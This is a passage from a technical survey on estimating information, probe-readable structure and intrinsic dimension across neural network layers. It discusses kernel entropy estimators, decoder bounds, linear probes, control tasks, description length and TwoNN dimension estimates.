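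The formula fails if both kernels are too narrow. Every image is then dissimilar to every other in both matrices, all three entropies equal $\log_2 N$, and the mutual information is estimated as $\log_2 N$ even if the variables are unrelated. *On the Information Plane of Autoencoders* (Tapia and Estévez, 2020) reports this failure with 128 samples of two Gaussian variables in 1,000 dimensions. With a commonly used rule for the width, the estimates were almost exactly 7 bits, or $\log_2 128$. The true value is 0 for uncorrelated variables and grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

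With a better width, the estimates followed the shape of the true curve but not its values. *Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Tensor Kernels and Matrix-Based Entropy* (Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues, 2023) similarly reports a correlation of about 0.99 between estimated and exact values for Gaussian variables in about 100 dimensions, although the values differed. The method can therefore track a trend, but its values in bits are not comparable with Shannon information.

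### Redundancy and synergy between feature maps

Yu, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks with Information Theory*, extended the method to convolutional layers. They computed a similarity matrix for each feature map and multiplied the matrices to obtain the layer's entropy. In small networks trained on four image datasets, the estimated information about the input mostly obeyed the data processing inequality.

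On Fruits 360, a dataset of fruit photographs in 111 classes, the estimates reached their maximum of 4.73 bits with only 6 filters in the first layer, 12 in the second and 16 in the third. This is the entropy that the method assigns to the input images. Adding more filters improved accuracy at first, even though the estimated information stayed the same. Yu and colleagues therefore asked how the information is shared among the feature maps.

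A framework called partial information decomposition divides what two feature maps reveal about the input into four parts. Redundant information is available from either map, each map may have some unique information, and synergistic information is available only from both together. Researchers can measure only three quantities, namely the information in each map and in the pair, which is not enough to determine four unknowns. Yu and colleagues worked with combinations instead, mainly

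$$I(X;T_1) + I(X;T_2) - I(X;T_1,T_2) = \text{redundancy} - \text{synergy}.$$

If two maps both separate cats from dogs, this is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If one map separates cats from dogs and the other separates two lighting conditions, it is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits.

The average difference over pairs of maps was positive in every network, but it became a smaller share of the total as layers gained filters. Yu and colleagues concluded that redundancy outweighs synergy, and that wider layers may be more accurate because they shift the balance towards synergy. They cautiously suggested that a network needs several layers to capture structure at different scales, although each layer loses information. They also suggested that it needs enough filters to preserve the input and reach a good balance, but that adding more after that may not help. They tested a rule for choosing the number of filters, which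 kept 5 of 128 in one layer and 21 of 512 in another, and judged that this was probably too few.

The positive sign is weak evidence about what the networks learned, because the difference can never be negative. A map's exact information about the image equals its entropy, so the difference is $H(T_1) + H(T_2) - H(T_1,T_2)$, the mutual information between the two maps. Its decline in wider layers suggests that pairs of maps overlap less, which can happen without synergy.

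The early maximum is also doubtful, because each additional filter multiplies the similarities between images by another number between 0 and 1. Once all images in a batch of 128 are dissimilar, the entropy of the layer and the joint entropy are both 7 bits. These two terms cancel, so the formula returns the entropy of the input, 4.73 bits, whatever the filters compute.

### One kernel for the whole layer

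In wide layers, multiplying the similarities from each map can give a product near zero even for very similar images. If two images have a similarity of 0.99 in each of 512 maps, the product is $0.99^{512}$, or about 0.006. Yu and colleagues found that in VGG-16 the product was nearly zero for all pairs of different images. When Jónsson and colleagues tried the method on the same architecture, the estimates violated the data processing inequality.

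Wickstrøm and colleagues replaced the product with a tensor kernel, which treats all of a layer's feature maps as one long vector and computes a single similarity from it. In *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Rényi's Entropy* (2019), an earlier version of this work, they proved that the two methods are identical if every map has the same kernel width, since multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The improvement therefore depends on choosing a width that suits the whole layer. For each layer, they tried widths between 0.1 and 10 times the mean distance between images and picked the one whose similarity matrix best matched the labels, with high similarity within classes and low similarity between them.

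They used this method to follow VGG-16 as it trained on CIFAR-10. On the training images, several layers first gained information about the input and the label, then lost some of the information about the input. On test images, only the output layer showed this loss. In a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, the information in the hidden layers barely changed.

The data processing inequality held between all neighbouring layers of VGG-16 except one pair, where the estimated information about the input rose. Wickstrøm and colleagues regarded this general compliance as a sign of a good estimator, but it is weak evidence, because any measure that decreases with clustering would also fall with depth if images gathered into ever tighter groups. Geiger attributed the compression to the similarity matrix approaching one block per class as images of the same class move together and the classes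 move apart. Using the labels to choose the kernel width makes the estimate especially sensitive to such blocks, although information about the input should not depend on the labels.

### Correcting for scale and layer width

Tapia and Estévez tested the kernel method on autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. If the reproduction is nearly perfect, no layer can have lost much information, so a large drop in the estimate must be an error.

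An earlier study of autoencoders had reported compression when the middle layer was large. Tapia and Estévez reproduced the result on MNIST with a middle layer of 32 units. One later layer appeared to hold much more information about the input than the middle layer that fed it. The information estimates fell in layers where the variance of the activations was falling, and the one later layer whose variance did not fall showed no compression.

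Layer width has an equally strong effect. If every unit has a variance of 1, the average squared distance between two random points in a layer of $d$ units is $2d$. With $\sigma = 10$, two points at this typical distance have a similarity of 0.90 in a layer of 10 units but 0.00005 in a layer of 1,000. The wider layer therefore appears to hold more information only because it has more units.

To correct for both effects, Tapia and Estévez scaled each unit to a variance of 1 and made the kernel width proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. The compression in the 32-unit autoencoder disappeared. The estimates still fell towards the middle when the middle layer had only two units, which does restrict the information. The correction was incomplete because some layers remained in the wrong order. The estimates also covered a narrower range in wide layers, which makes differences there harder to detect.

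The method remains in use, with corrections. *IBNorm* (2025) scales each image's activations to length 1 before applying a kernel of fixed width, so that only the angles between them matter. *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) tracks information through convolutional networks using a kernel width calculated from the samples. *SMILE* (2026), a system for medical diagnosis, includes the estimate in its training objective because it requires no additional model.

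The geometric reading of binning also applies to all of these versions. They have no bin boundaries, but they depend entirely on distances relative to a chosen scale. Correcting for the size of the activations removes the effect of overall shrinkage but not the effect of clustering. The entropy of the eigenvalues is therefore better understood as a measure of how spread out the images are, closely related to estimates of dimension.

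### Reconstructing images from a layer

A decoder does not need a fixed scale for distances. If the activations shrink a hundredfold, it can learn to multiply them by 100. It estimates mutual information by trying to predict the image $X$ from the activations $T$. If it assigns the correct image a probability $q(X \mid T)$, then

$$I(X;T) \ge H(X) + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(X \mid T)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images. Suppose a layer reveals only whether one of the four photographs shows a cat or a dog. The best decoder gives each of the two remaining candidates a probability of ½, so the bound is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. A decoder that ignores the layer gives all four photographs a probability of ¼, and the bound is 0. The estimate can therefore be low because the layer lacks information or because the decoder is poor.

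Darlow and Storkey (2020), in *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?*, applied this to a 21-layer ResNet. Their decoder was PixelCNN++, a network that predicts an image one pixel at a time from the preceding pixels and, in this case, a layer's activations. They divided CINIC-10, a set of 270,000 small photographs in ten classes, into three equal parts: one to train the ResNet, one to train the decoders and one to make the measurements.

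The estimated information about the input rose for the first five to ten passes through the data and then fell. Darlow and Storkey also used the decoders to generate new images from a layer's activations. If a feature varies between these images, the decoder could not recover it from the layer.

| Layer | Estimated loss after the peak | What varied in the generated images |
|---|---|---|
| End of the second group of blocks | 385 bits | Overall hue and colour |
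| End of the third group | 173 bits | Colours of backgrounds and vehicles |
| After the final averaging step | 97 bits | Also larger departures from the original picture |

These losses are small. The largest is about 3.5% of the roughly 11,000 bits that a PixelCNN++ given no activations needed to encode an image. The size of a loss was also a poor guide to what the layer had lost, since the layer with the largest loss still preserved the structure of the picture. At the end of the third group, the estimate was higher in the untrained network than in the trained one, but images generated from the untrained layer were poor examples of their class.

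The generated images are better evidence of abstraction, meaning insensitivity to irrelevant details, than the number of bits. After training, images generated from a photograph of a horse still showed horses, but the background colour varied. The network kept some irrelevant details, such as trees behind a truck, which reappeared in images generated from the last layer measured.

The decoders were still learning after 250 passes through the data, which took about 15 days per run on one GPU. Some differences between layers could therefore reflect how quickly a decoder learns to use each layer. Darlow and Storkey also trained the ResNet as an autoencoder and again found compression, although no part of the input is irrelevant to that task. They suggested the network might discard some information to make its representation easier to decode.

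Darlow and Storkey acknowledged that their method essentially estimates usable information, which is the information a particular kind of model can extract. The decoder estimate does not depend directly on distance, as binning and kernel estimates do, but it also does not measure the exact mutual information. An invertible network such as the i-RevNet keeps all the information in its input, but a decoder might still recover less from its later layers if it failed to learn the inverse. Geiger considered it unclear how a fall in such an estimate relates to geometric compression.

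### Which comparisons are fair

Estimates are safest to compare between two states of the same layer, such as before and after training, because the number of units stays the same. Kernel estimates still need a correction for the scale of the activations, and decoder estimates need decoders with the same design and amount of training.

Comparing kernel estimates across layers requires using the same images and adjusting the kernel width to each layer's typical distances. The result shows which layer is more clustered relative to its own spread. With a fixed width, the estimate also depends on the size of the activations and the number of units. Decoder estimates are all in bits of information about the input image, but each is only a lower bound, so the difference between two of them does not bound the true difference. If two layers hold the same amount of information but one decoder's estimate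 is 100 bits further below the true value, the layers appear to differ by 100 bits.

As with binning, estimates from different methods are not comparable. Jónsson and colleagues eventually used a neural estimator, which learns to distinguish matching pairs of images and activations from mismatched ones. They found compression mainly in the later layers of VGG-16, whereas Darlow and Storkey, using a different estimator and a different network, found the largest loss of information in an earlier layer.

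Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantification and Analysis of Layer-wise and Pixel-wise Information Discarding*, measured how much information about each pixel a layer discards. They added random noise to each pixel and looked for the largest amounts that would keep the layer's activations within a set distance of their original values. They scaled this distance by each layer's response to very slight noise so that layers could be compared. The more noise a pixel tolerates, the more of its information counts as discarded, with each doubling of the noise adding one bit.

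This measure also shows where in the image information is lost. Ma and colleagues subtracted the average loss for pixels on the object from the average for background pixels, and found that the difference was usually larger in more accurate networks. Because of the scaling, however, a layer's score would stay the same if it became half as sensitive to every pixel. The noise also varies independently from pixel to pixel, whereas a change in lighting or position alters many pixels together, so a layer that tolerates the noise may still be sensitive to those changes.

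## Linear probes and the information a layer makes easy to read

Recovering only the label from a layer is far cheaper than reconstructing the whole image. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a linear classifier on the activations of each layer of several convolutional networks, and called these classifiers probes. For a layer with activations $h$, the probe computes

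$$\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

The probe gives each class a score, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Training changes only the weights $W$ and constants $b$, not the network. It minimises the log loss, the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the probe gives to the correct class. Every local minimum of this loss is also a global minimum, so differences between layers should not come from unlucky training runs.

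### Error rates by layer

The smallest of their networks classified MNIST digits with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. After training, the probes' test error fell at almost every step from input to output, although layers with random weights had already reduced it from 8% to 2% before training.

Alain and Bengio also probed a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Its layers have too many activations for a probe of manageable size, so the researchers averaged each channel over all image positions and gave the probe one number per channel. The network's 16 residual blocks form four groups, with more channels in each successive group.

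| Part of the network | Numbers the probe receives | Error after the first block | Error after the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 | 99% | 99% |
| First group | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| Second group | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| Third group | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| Fourth group | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

The 99% error at the input does not show how well a linear classifier would do on all the pixels, because averaging left the probe with only the photograph's mean red, green and blue values. The probes also grew with depth, from about 4,000 weights at the input to about 2 million in the fourth group, and a larger probe can reach a lower error for that reason alone. But 53 of the 68 percentage points by which the error fell came within individual groups, where probe size stayed the same, so probe size cannot explain most of the decrease.

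For a third network, Inception v3, they gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen activations. The error again fell almost steadily with depth. They acknowledged that the comparison was not quite fair, since 1,000 activations are a quarter of a layer with 4,000 but only about 0.2% of one with 426,320.

The regularity of these curves surprised Alain and Bengio. Training penalises errors only at the output, where the network's own classifier is linear. The last hidden layer therefore has to become easy for a linear probe to read, but the training objective doesn't require this of earlier layers.

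### Usable information

Under the data processing inequality, a later layer cannot hold more information about the label than an earlier one, yet probes on later layers predict the label better. Alain and Bengio illustrated this apparent contradiction with a picture of a lion and the same picture printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognise the lion only in the picture.

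The contradiction disappears once the quantity that a probe measures has its own definition. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start by choosing a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty about the label $Y$ given a layer $T$ is the lowest log loss that the family can reach or approach:

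$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid T) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[T](Y)\right],$$

where $f[T](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the correct label. Usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in this uncertainty compared with a prediction made without the layer:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(T \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid T).$$

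Usable information equals mutual information when $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, but processing can increase usable information when $\mathcal{V}$ contains only some of them. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message and its decrypted text hold the same information about the sender's plans, but a reader who cannot break the code can use only the decrypted text.

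Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the error of estimating it from a finite sample. For a simple family of predictors, such as linear ones with bounded weights, the bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples.

### Two bits and their XOR

Usable information can rise while the total stays the same. For example, suppose the label is the XOR of two random bits, $a$ and $b$, so it is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) treats this as the standard case of synergistic information, because each bit alone gives 0 bits of information about the label and the pair gives 1 bit.

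| $a$ | $b$ | Label | Product $ab$ | $2a + 2b - 4ab - 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A linear probe on the two bits computes a score $s = w_1a + w_2b + c$ and gives label 1 a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Classifying every row correctly would require high scores in the two middle rows and low scores in the other two. The scores in each pair of rows add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2c$, so the average score is the same for both labels, whatever the weights. Log loss penalises a confident mistake more than it rewards a confident correct answer, so the probe's loss is lowest when it gives both labels a probability of ½ in every row. That loss is 1 bit, the same as without the layer, so the usable information is 0 bits.

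Suppose the next layer keeps both bits and appends their product, which a single ReLU unit can compute as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$. A linear probe can then use $k$ times the expression in the last column as its score, where $k$ is a constant. The score is $k$ for label 1 and $-k$ for label 0. With $k = 5$ the loss is about 0.01 bits, and it approaches 0 as $k$ grows, so the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both layers, because the two bits determine the label.

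At the first layer, a linear probe can reach 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the usable information is zero. It does this with a boundary that separates one of the four cases from the rest, which classifies three of the four correctly. Most published probe curves show accuracy or error, which don't necessarily change in step with usable information.

Trained networks can show the same jump. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes small transformers that learned to compute an XOR of neighbouring bits. Linear probes could partly read the individual neighbours after the first layer, but their accuracy on the XOR stayed at chance until the second layer, where it rose to 98.4%.

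For image classifiers, the best evidence comes from the i-RevNet, which loses no information before its final averaging step. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the output of each block, using 100 ImageNet classes. Both became more accurate with depth, as in an ordinary ResNet, and the gain was especially large over the last three layers. The classifiers received only a summary of each layer, its activations averaged over positions, and the number of channels grew with depth here too. Even so, the network made the classes easier to separate without discarding information.

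### Weak or strong probes

The shape of the curve depends on the probe. In the example of two bits and their XOR, a probe with its own hidden layer can compute the XOR from the two bits. It extracts 1 bit of information from both layers, so its curve is flat, while the linear probe's curve rises from 0 to 1 bit.

In practice, a larger probe can also do worse. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) reports on probes trained to predict the distance of objects from the camera, using the layers of a vision transformer. The linear probe did best on layer 8, with an average error of 0.875 metres. A probe with a hidden layer and 257 times as many weights did best on layer 6, with an error of 0.92 metres. The larger probe could in principle have matched the linear one, and the paper attributes its higher error to overfitting. The choice of probe also changed which layer appeared best.

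Alain and Bengio preferred linear probes partly because they are easy to train reliably. Others favour simple probes because a powerful one might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the layer contains. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, favoured powerful probes instead. They defined probing as estimating mutual information. The label's entropy minus the probe's log loss gives a lower bound on that information, as it does for an image decoder.

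With ten equally common classes, the label has an entropy of 3.32 bits. A probe with a loss of 1 bit shows that the layer holds at least 2.32 bits about the label, and a stronger probe with a loss of 0.3 bits shows that it holds at least 3.02. The stronger probe gives an estimate closer to the true value, so on this view researchers should always use the best probe they can train. There is then no separate question of whether the probe has "learned the task", because researchers find the information in a layer by training a probe to predict the label from it.

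Pimentel and colleagues tested this on BERT, a language model, in eleven languages. They compared it with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, BERT provided more information than fastText in only five languages, and by less than 9%. For grammatical relations between words, the largest gain was 12%, in English. Some of the measured gains were negative, although the true gains cannot be, and Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to training the probes on limited data.

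Pimentel and colleagues also proved that a perfect probe would find exactly as much information in BERT's output as in the original sentence, provided that no two sentences produce the same activations. The argument also applies to image classifiers. If every image has its own activations in every layer, a perfect probe would find the same amount of information in each layer, so any rise in a probe curve comes only from the probe's limits. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this and suggested studying how easily information can be extracted instead, but they did not define ease of extraction.

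The strongest probe is therefore the wrong tool for studying depth trends, because it removes the effect that researchers want to measure. A linear probe is reasonable for comparing layers with what the network's final classifier needs, but it is a poor guide to what the next layer can use, since that layer usually includes a ReLU. In the XOR example, a linear probe extracts nothing from the two bits, but one ReLU unit is enough to make the label readable.

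Testing probes of several sizes shows how much a result depends on probe size. Spiridonov and colleagues did this with decoders that reconstruct a layer's input instead of predicting a label. The difference between trained and random layers had the same sign for the smallest and largest decoders in 18 of 20 cases.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model with two main layers, to assign one of 45 parts of speech to each word in a sentence. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be a verb. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity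 as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The extra 0.1 points of accuracy therefore came with a much greater ability to memorise. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units raised the selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy. Dropout, the most common method for restraining probes, did not help consistently.

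Pimentel and colleagues objected that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so a good probe should not lose points for it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity seemed misleading. Its new type of probe reached 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but another test indicated the opposite.

Control tasks do not transfer directly to images. They work for words because the same word appears in both the training and test data, so a memorised tag is useful. A photograph normally appears only once, so a probe trained on shuffled labels will score at about chance on new photographs however much it can memorise. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) used shuffled labels to check probes for concepts such as ambition in language models. Such a test can expose some errors in the experiment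 but cannot measure the probe's capacity. In a more informative check, the paper compressed the activations until the probe had fewer than 80 weights, and the probe still worked well.

A useful control for images would need to assign random labels by something that recurs, such as the dog breed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to language models in this way. The suspected shortcut was a step's position in the chain of reasoning, so one control gives all steps at the same position the same random label.

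### Description length

Accuracy can also be too close to its maximum to distinguish layers. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), linear probes on trained versions of a language model reached at least 99% accuracy for 145 or more of 164 properties. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it.

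In online coding, two people both have a layer's activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without compression. Both people then train the same probe on these labels, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next batch, since labels to which the probe assigns higher probability need fewer bits. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat until every label has been sent. The total number of bits sent is the description length.

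Suppose probes on two layers classify 1,000 images from two equally common classes, and both end up with perfect accuracy. The probe on one layer needs 10 examples to get there, and the probe on the other needs 500. If each label takes 1 bit to encode until the probe has learned the task and almost none afterwards, the description lengths are about 10 and 500 bits, even though the accuracies are the same.

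A second method, variational coding, counts the bits needed to send both the probe's weights and the labels. A weight that can vary without much effect on the predictions needs little precision and therefore few bits, so a simple rule gives a short code.

Voita and Titov applied both methods to ELMo and Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. On the first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for parts of speech and 91.9% for the control task. The description lengths were much further apart, at 85 kilobits for parts of speech and 470 for the control with variational coding, and 96 and 515 with online coding. On the word vectors that feed into the first layer, the control task had the higher accuracy, 96.3% compared with 93.7%, but also the longer code, 267 kilobits compared with 163.

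Description length was also more stable. With one random seed, the probe was more accurate on the first layer than on the second, and with another seed the order was reversed. The description lengths always put the first layer ahead. This contradicts the ranking by selectivity, although the model and the task are the same:

| Score for parts of speech in ELMo | First layer | Second layer | Better layer |
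|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe | 97.2% | 96.6% | First |
| Selectivity of a linear probe | 26.0 points | 31.4 points | Second |
| Description length with two hidden layers | 85 kilobits | 103 kilobits | First |

Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words, which helps a probe guess their parts of speech. Selectivity penalizes the layer for this, but description length does not. The ranking of layers by how easy they are to read therefore depends on the measure, even for one property of one model.

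These results all come from language models, and the method may behave differently on images. Variational and online codes agreed closely for ELMo, but Voita and Titov noted that an earlier study by Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier had found variational codes far longer than online ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Online coding is probably the safer choice for image classifiers.

### What a rising curve establishes

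If probes of the same type and size predict the label better from later layers, those layers have made the label easier to read. This is abstraction in one measurable sense, and adding layers does not guarantee it. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) reports that in image classifiers built from randomly connected logic gates, probe accuracy slowly fell with depth after the first few layers, but it rose steadily when every layer also had direct access to the input. Determining whether a rise comes from training or from the architecture requires probing untrained networks as well.

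The difference between two points on the curve can understate what the later layer contributes. Suppose a layer outputs only the product of the two bits in the XOR example. A linear probe extracts 0.31 bits about the label from the product and 0 from the original bits, so the layer seems to add 0.31 bits. But a linear probe given both the bits and the product extracts the full 1 bit. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures what a layer adds to a baseline by comparing a probe on the baseline alone with a probe on the baseline and the layer combined.

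The curve also depends on which label the probe predicts. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, trained a 19-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10. Probes for the ten training classes reached 98% of the network's final accuracy by the seventh layer and improved little after that. They then took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and trained probes to predict ten classes from CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. In most cases, the accuracy of these probes peaked just before the layer where accuracy on the training classes levelled off, and fell in later layers. The late layers kept the trained distinctions easy to read while others became harder, so they had not become more abstract in any general sense.

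A layer can make classes easy to read and still be sensitive to nuisances. In the i-RevNet, classes become easier to separate in later layers, but those layers still contain the lighting and position of every object. The network also may not use the information a probe can read. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which a linear probe could detect a property of a traffic scene but the model answered the question about it incorrectly.

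## Intrinsic dimension across layers

Unlike probes, intrinsic dimension doesn't require labels, because it depends only on how the images are arranged in a layer. For example, photographs of a cup on a turntable might each have 150,528 pixel values, but if only the turntable's angle varies, the photographs lie on a curve in pixel space and have an intrinsic dimension of 1. If the brightness of the lighting also varies, it takes two numbers to describe a photograph, and the dimension is 2. A layer whose activations didn't depend on brightness would bring the dimension back to 1. A fall in dimension with depth could therefore be a sign of abstraction, in the sense of insensitivity to nuisance variables such as lighting.

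### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which points vary most. It overestimates the dimension of curved data. For example, a circle has dimension 1, but PCA needs two directions to describe it. Most studies of networks therefore use methods based only on each point's close neighbours, because a small piece of a curved surface is nearly flat. The most common is TwoNN, which Elena Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017. It needs only two distances for each point, $r_1$ to the nearest neighbour and $r_2$ to the second nearest.

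Suppose the points lie at random, with constant density $\rho$, on a surface of dimension $d$. The ball that reaches from a point to its nearest neighbour has volume $v_1 = \omega r_1^d$, where $\omega$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The shell between the first and second neighbours has volume $v_2 = \omega(r_2^d - r_1^d)$. A region of volume $v$ is empty with probability $e^{-\rho v}$, so $v_1$ and $v_2$ are independent and follow the same exponential distribution. The ratio of two such volumes exceeds $t$ with probability $1/(1+t)$, whatever the density. If $\mu = r_2/r_1$, the ratio $v_2/v_1$ equals $\mu^d - 1$, and therefore

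$$P(\mu > m) = \frac{1}{1 + (m^d - 1)} = m^{-d}.$$

It follows that $\ln \mu$ has an average of $1/d$, which gives the estimate for $N$ points:

$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}.$$

| Dimension | Ratio of distances that half the points exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.072 |
| 100 | 1.0070 |
| 120 | 1.0058 |

In high dimensions, a point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away. The method uses the ratio of these two distances, so its estimate, unlike a binned estimate of mutual information, stays the same if all the activations shrink by the same factor.

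The estimate depends on how far away the neighbours are. Doimo placed 20,000 points along a spiral in a plane and added a little noise. Where neighbours were closer together than the size of the noise, the points spread out in two dimensions, and the estimate was 2. When he kept only a small random subset, the distances between neighbours were much larger than the size of the noise, and the estimate was 1.

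The method also underestimates high dimensions, because many points then lie near the edge of the data, where the density is not constant. Doimo estimated a dimension of 34 for 32,000 points in a 50-dimensional cube.

### Rise and fall in 14 networks

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) applied TwoNN to 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, eight VGG networks and five ResNets. They estimated the dimension of each of the seven largest classes separately, using 500 images per class, and averaged the results.

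In almost every network, the dimension rose and then fell. In the VGG and ResNet families, it peaked at 100 to 120, between 20% and 40% of the way through the network. AlexNet's rise was less pronounced. For the last hidden layer, Ansuini and colleagues used about 2,000 images from all classes and found dimensions from about 12 in ResNet152 to about 25 in AlexNet, although these layers have 512 to 4,096 units. Networks with a lower dimension in this layer were more accurate on test images. The dimension had a correlation of 0.94 with the error rate, measured as the share of images whose correct class was not among the network's five best guesses.

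The data were also strongly curved. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, TwoNN gave a dimension of about 18, but PCA needed about 200 components to capture 90% of the variance.

Ansuini and colleagues ran three controls:

- **Random weights.** In an untrained VGG-16, the curve was nearly flat. Their explanation was that the images start with a low dimension and that random layers roughly preserve it.
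- **Shuffled labels.** A small network trained on MNIST digits with random labels learned them all by heart. Its dimension grew in the second half of the network, almost to the maximum that the output layer allowed. With the correct labels, it fell.
- **Added brightness.** The small MNIST network normally showed no early rise. Ansuini and colleagues then added a random number between 0 and 100 to each image, the same for all its pixels. The estimated dimension of the input fell from about 13 to about 3, and a network trained on these images showed the rise and fall. Its accuracy was still about 98%.

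They concluded that the first layers remove irrelevant variation such as brightness, which makes the dimension rise, and that later layers compress what remains.

The controls with shuffled labels and added brightness come from one small network, and the flat curve comes from one architecture. Doimo found that the dimension in an untrained ResNet152 fell from 45 after the first convolution to 18. During training, the rise and fall appeared within the first 13 of 90 passes through the data. Later passes mostly lowered the dimension in the layers towards the output.

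### Why a layer cannot add dimensions

The early rise is a serious problem because the true intrinsic dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) proved this in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. If the turntable's angle and the lamp's brightness determine every pixel, those same two numbers also determine every activation in every later layer.

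The proof needs one condition to rule out exotic cases, such as a curve so crumpled that it fills a square. Each layer must be a Lipschitz map, which means that there is a constant $L$ such that

$$\lVert f(x) - f(y)\rVert \le L\,\lVert x - y\rVert$$

for any two inputs $x$ and $y$. No pair of points ends up more than $L$ times as far apart as before. Convolutions, ReLU, pooling, residual connections and batch normalisation in a trained network all satisfy this, and so does any sequence of them. The self-attention layers of transformers satisfy it as long as their inputs are bounded.

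Schulte and Rügamer define dimension by how fast the share of the data within a distance $r$ of a point shrinks as $r$ goes to zero. The share is proportional to $r$ on a line, to $r^2$ on a surface, and to $r^d$ in $d$ dimensions. If a layer $f$ stretches distances by at most a factor of $L$, it maps all the data within $r/L$ of an input $x$ to within $r$ of the output $f(x)$. The ball of radius $r$ around $f(x)$ therefore holds at least as much of the data as the ball of radius $r/L$ around $x$.

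Suppose the input is two-dimensional and the share within $r/L$ is $(r/L)^2$. If the output were three-dimensional, the share within $r$ would be $c\,r^3$ for some constant $c$. This share would have to be at least $r^2/L^2$, which is false when $r < 1/(cL^2)$. A larger $L$ only makes the contradiction appear at a smaller distance.

The true dimension can therefore only stay level or fall with depth, so the rise that Ansuini and colleagues measured must come from the estimator. A similar argument applies to mutual information, where the data processing inequality rules out increases that binned estimates show. Ansuini and colleagues warned that estimates above about 20 are only lower bounds, but that doesn't make the curve a valid comparison between layers. Comparing layers would require the estimates to be too low by a similar proportion in every layer, and then they could not rise either.

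Schulte and Rügamer showed that the theorem still holds if the images form several separate surfaces, one per class, since it applies to each surface separately. They also plotted the estimates for a ResNet-34 class by class. The estimates rose within individual classes too, which suggests that the rise doesn't come from mixing classes. The original curves were already averages of single-class estimates, so the new plots mainly rule out one or two odd classes as the cause.

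The fall in later layers is consistent with the theorem and may be partly real. But the estimator also produces a false rise, so its estimates are poor evidence for the fall. Schulte and Rügamer concluded that the curves don't indicate the true dimension, even in relative terms.

### From a strip to a square

However, the theorem concerns what happens as distances shrink to zero, and nobody has enough images to measure that. Ansuini and colleagues themselves wrote that the dimension of real data depends on the scale. Perhaps the curve correctly describes the data at the distances between actual images, and that is the scale that matters for classification.

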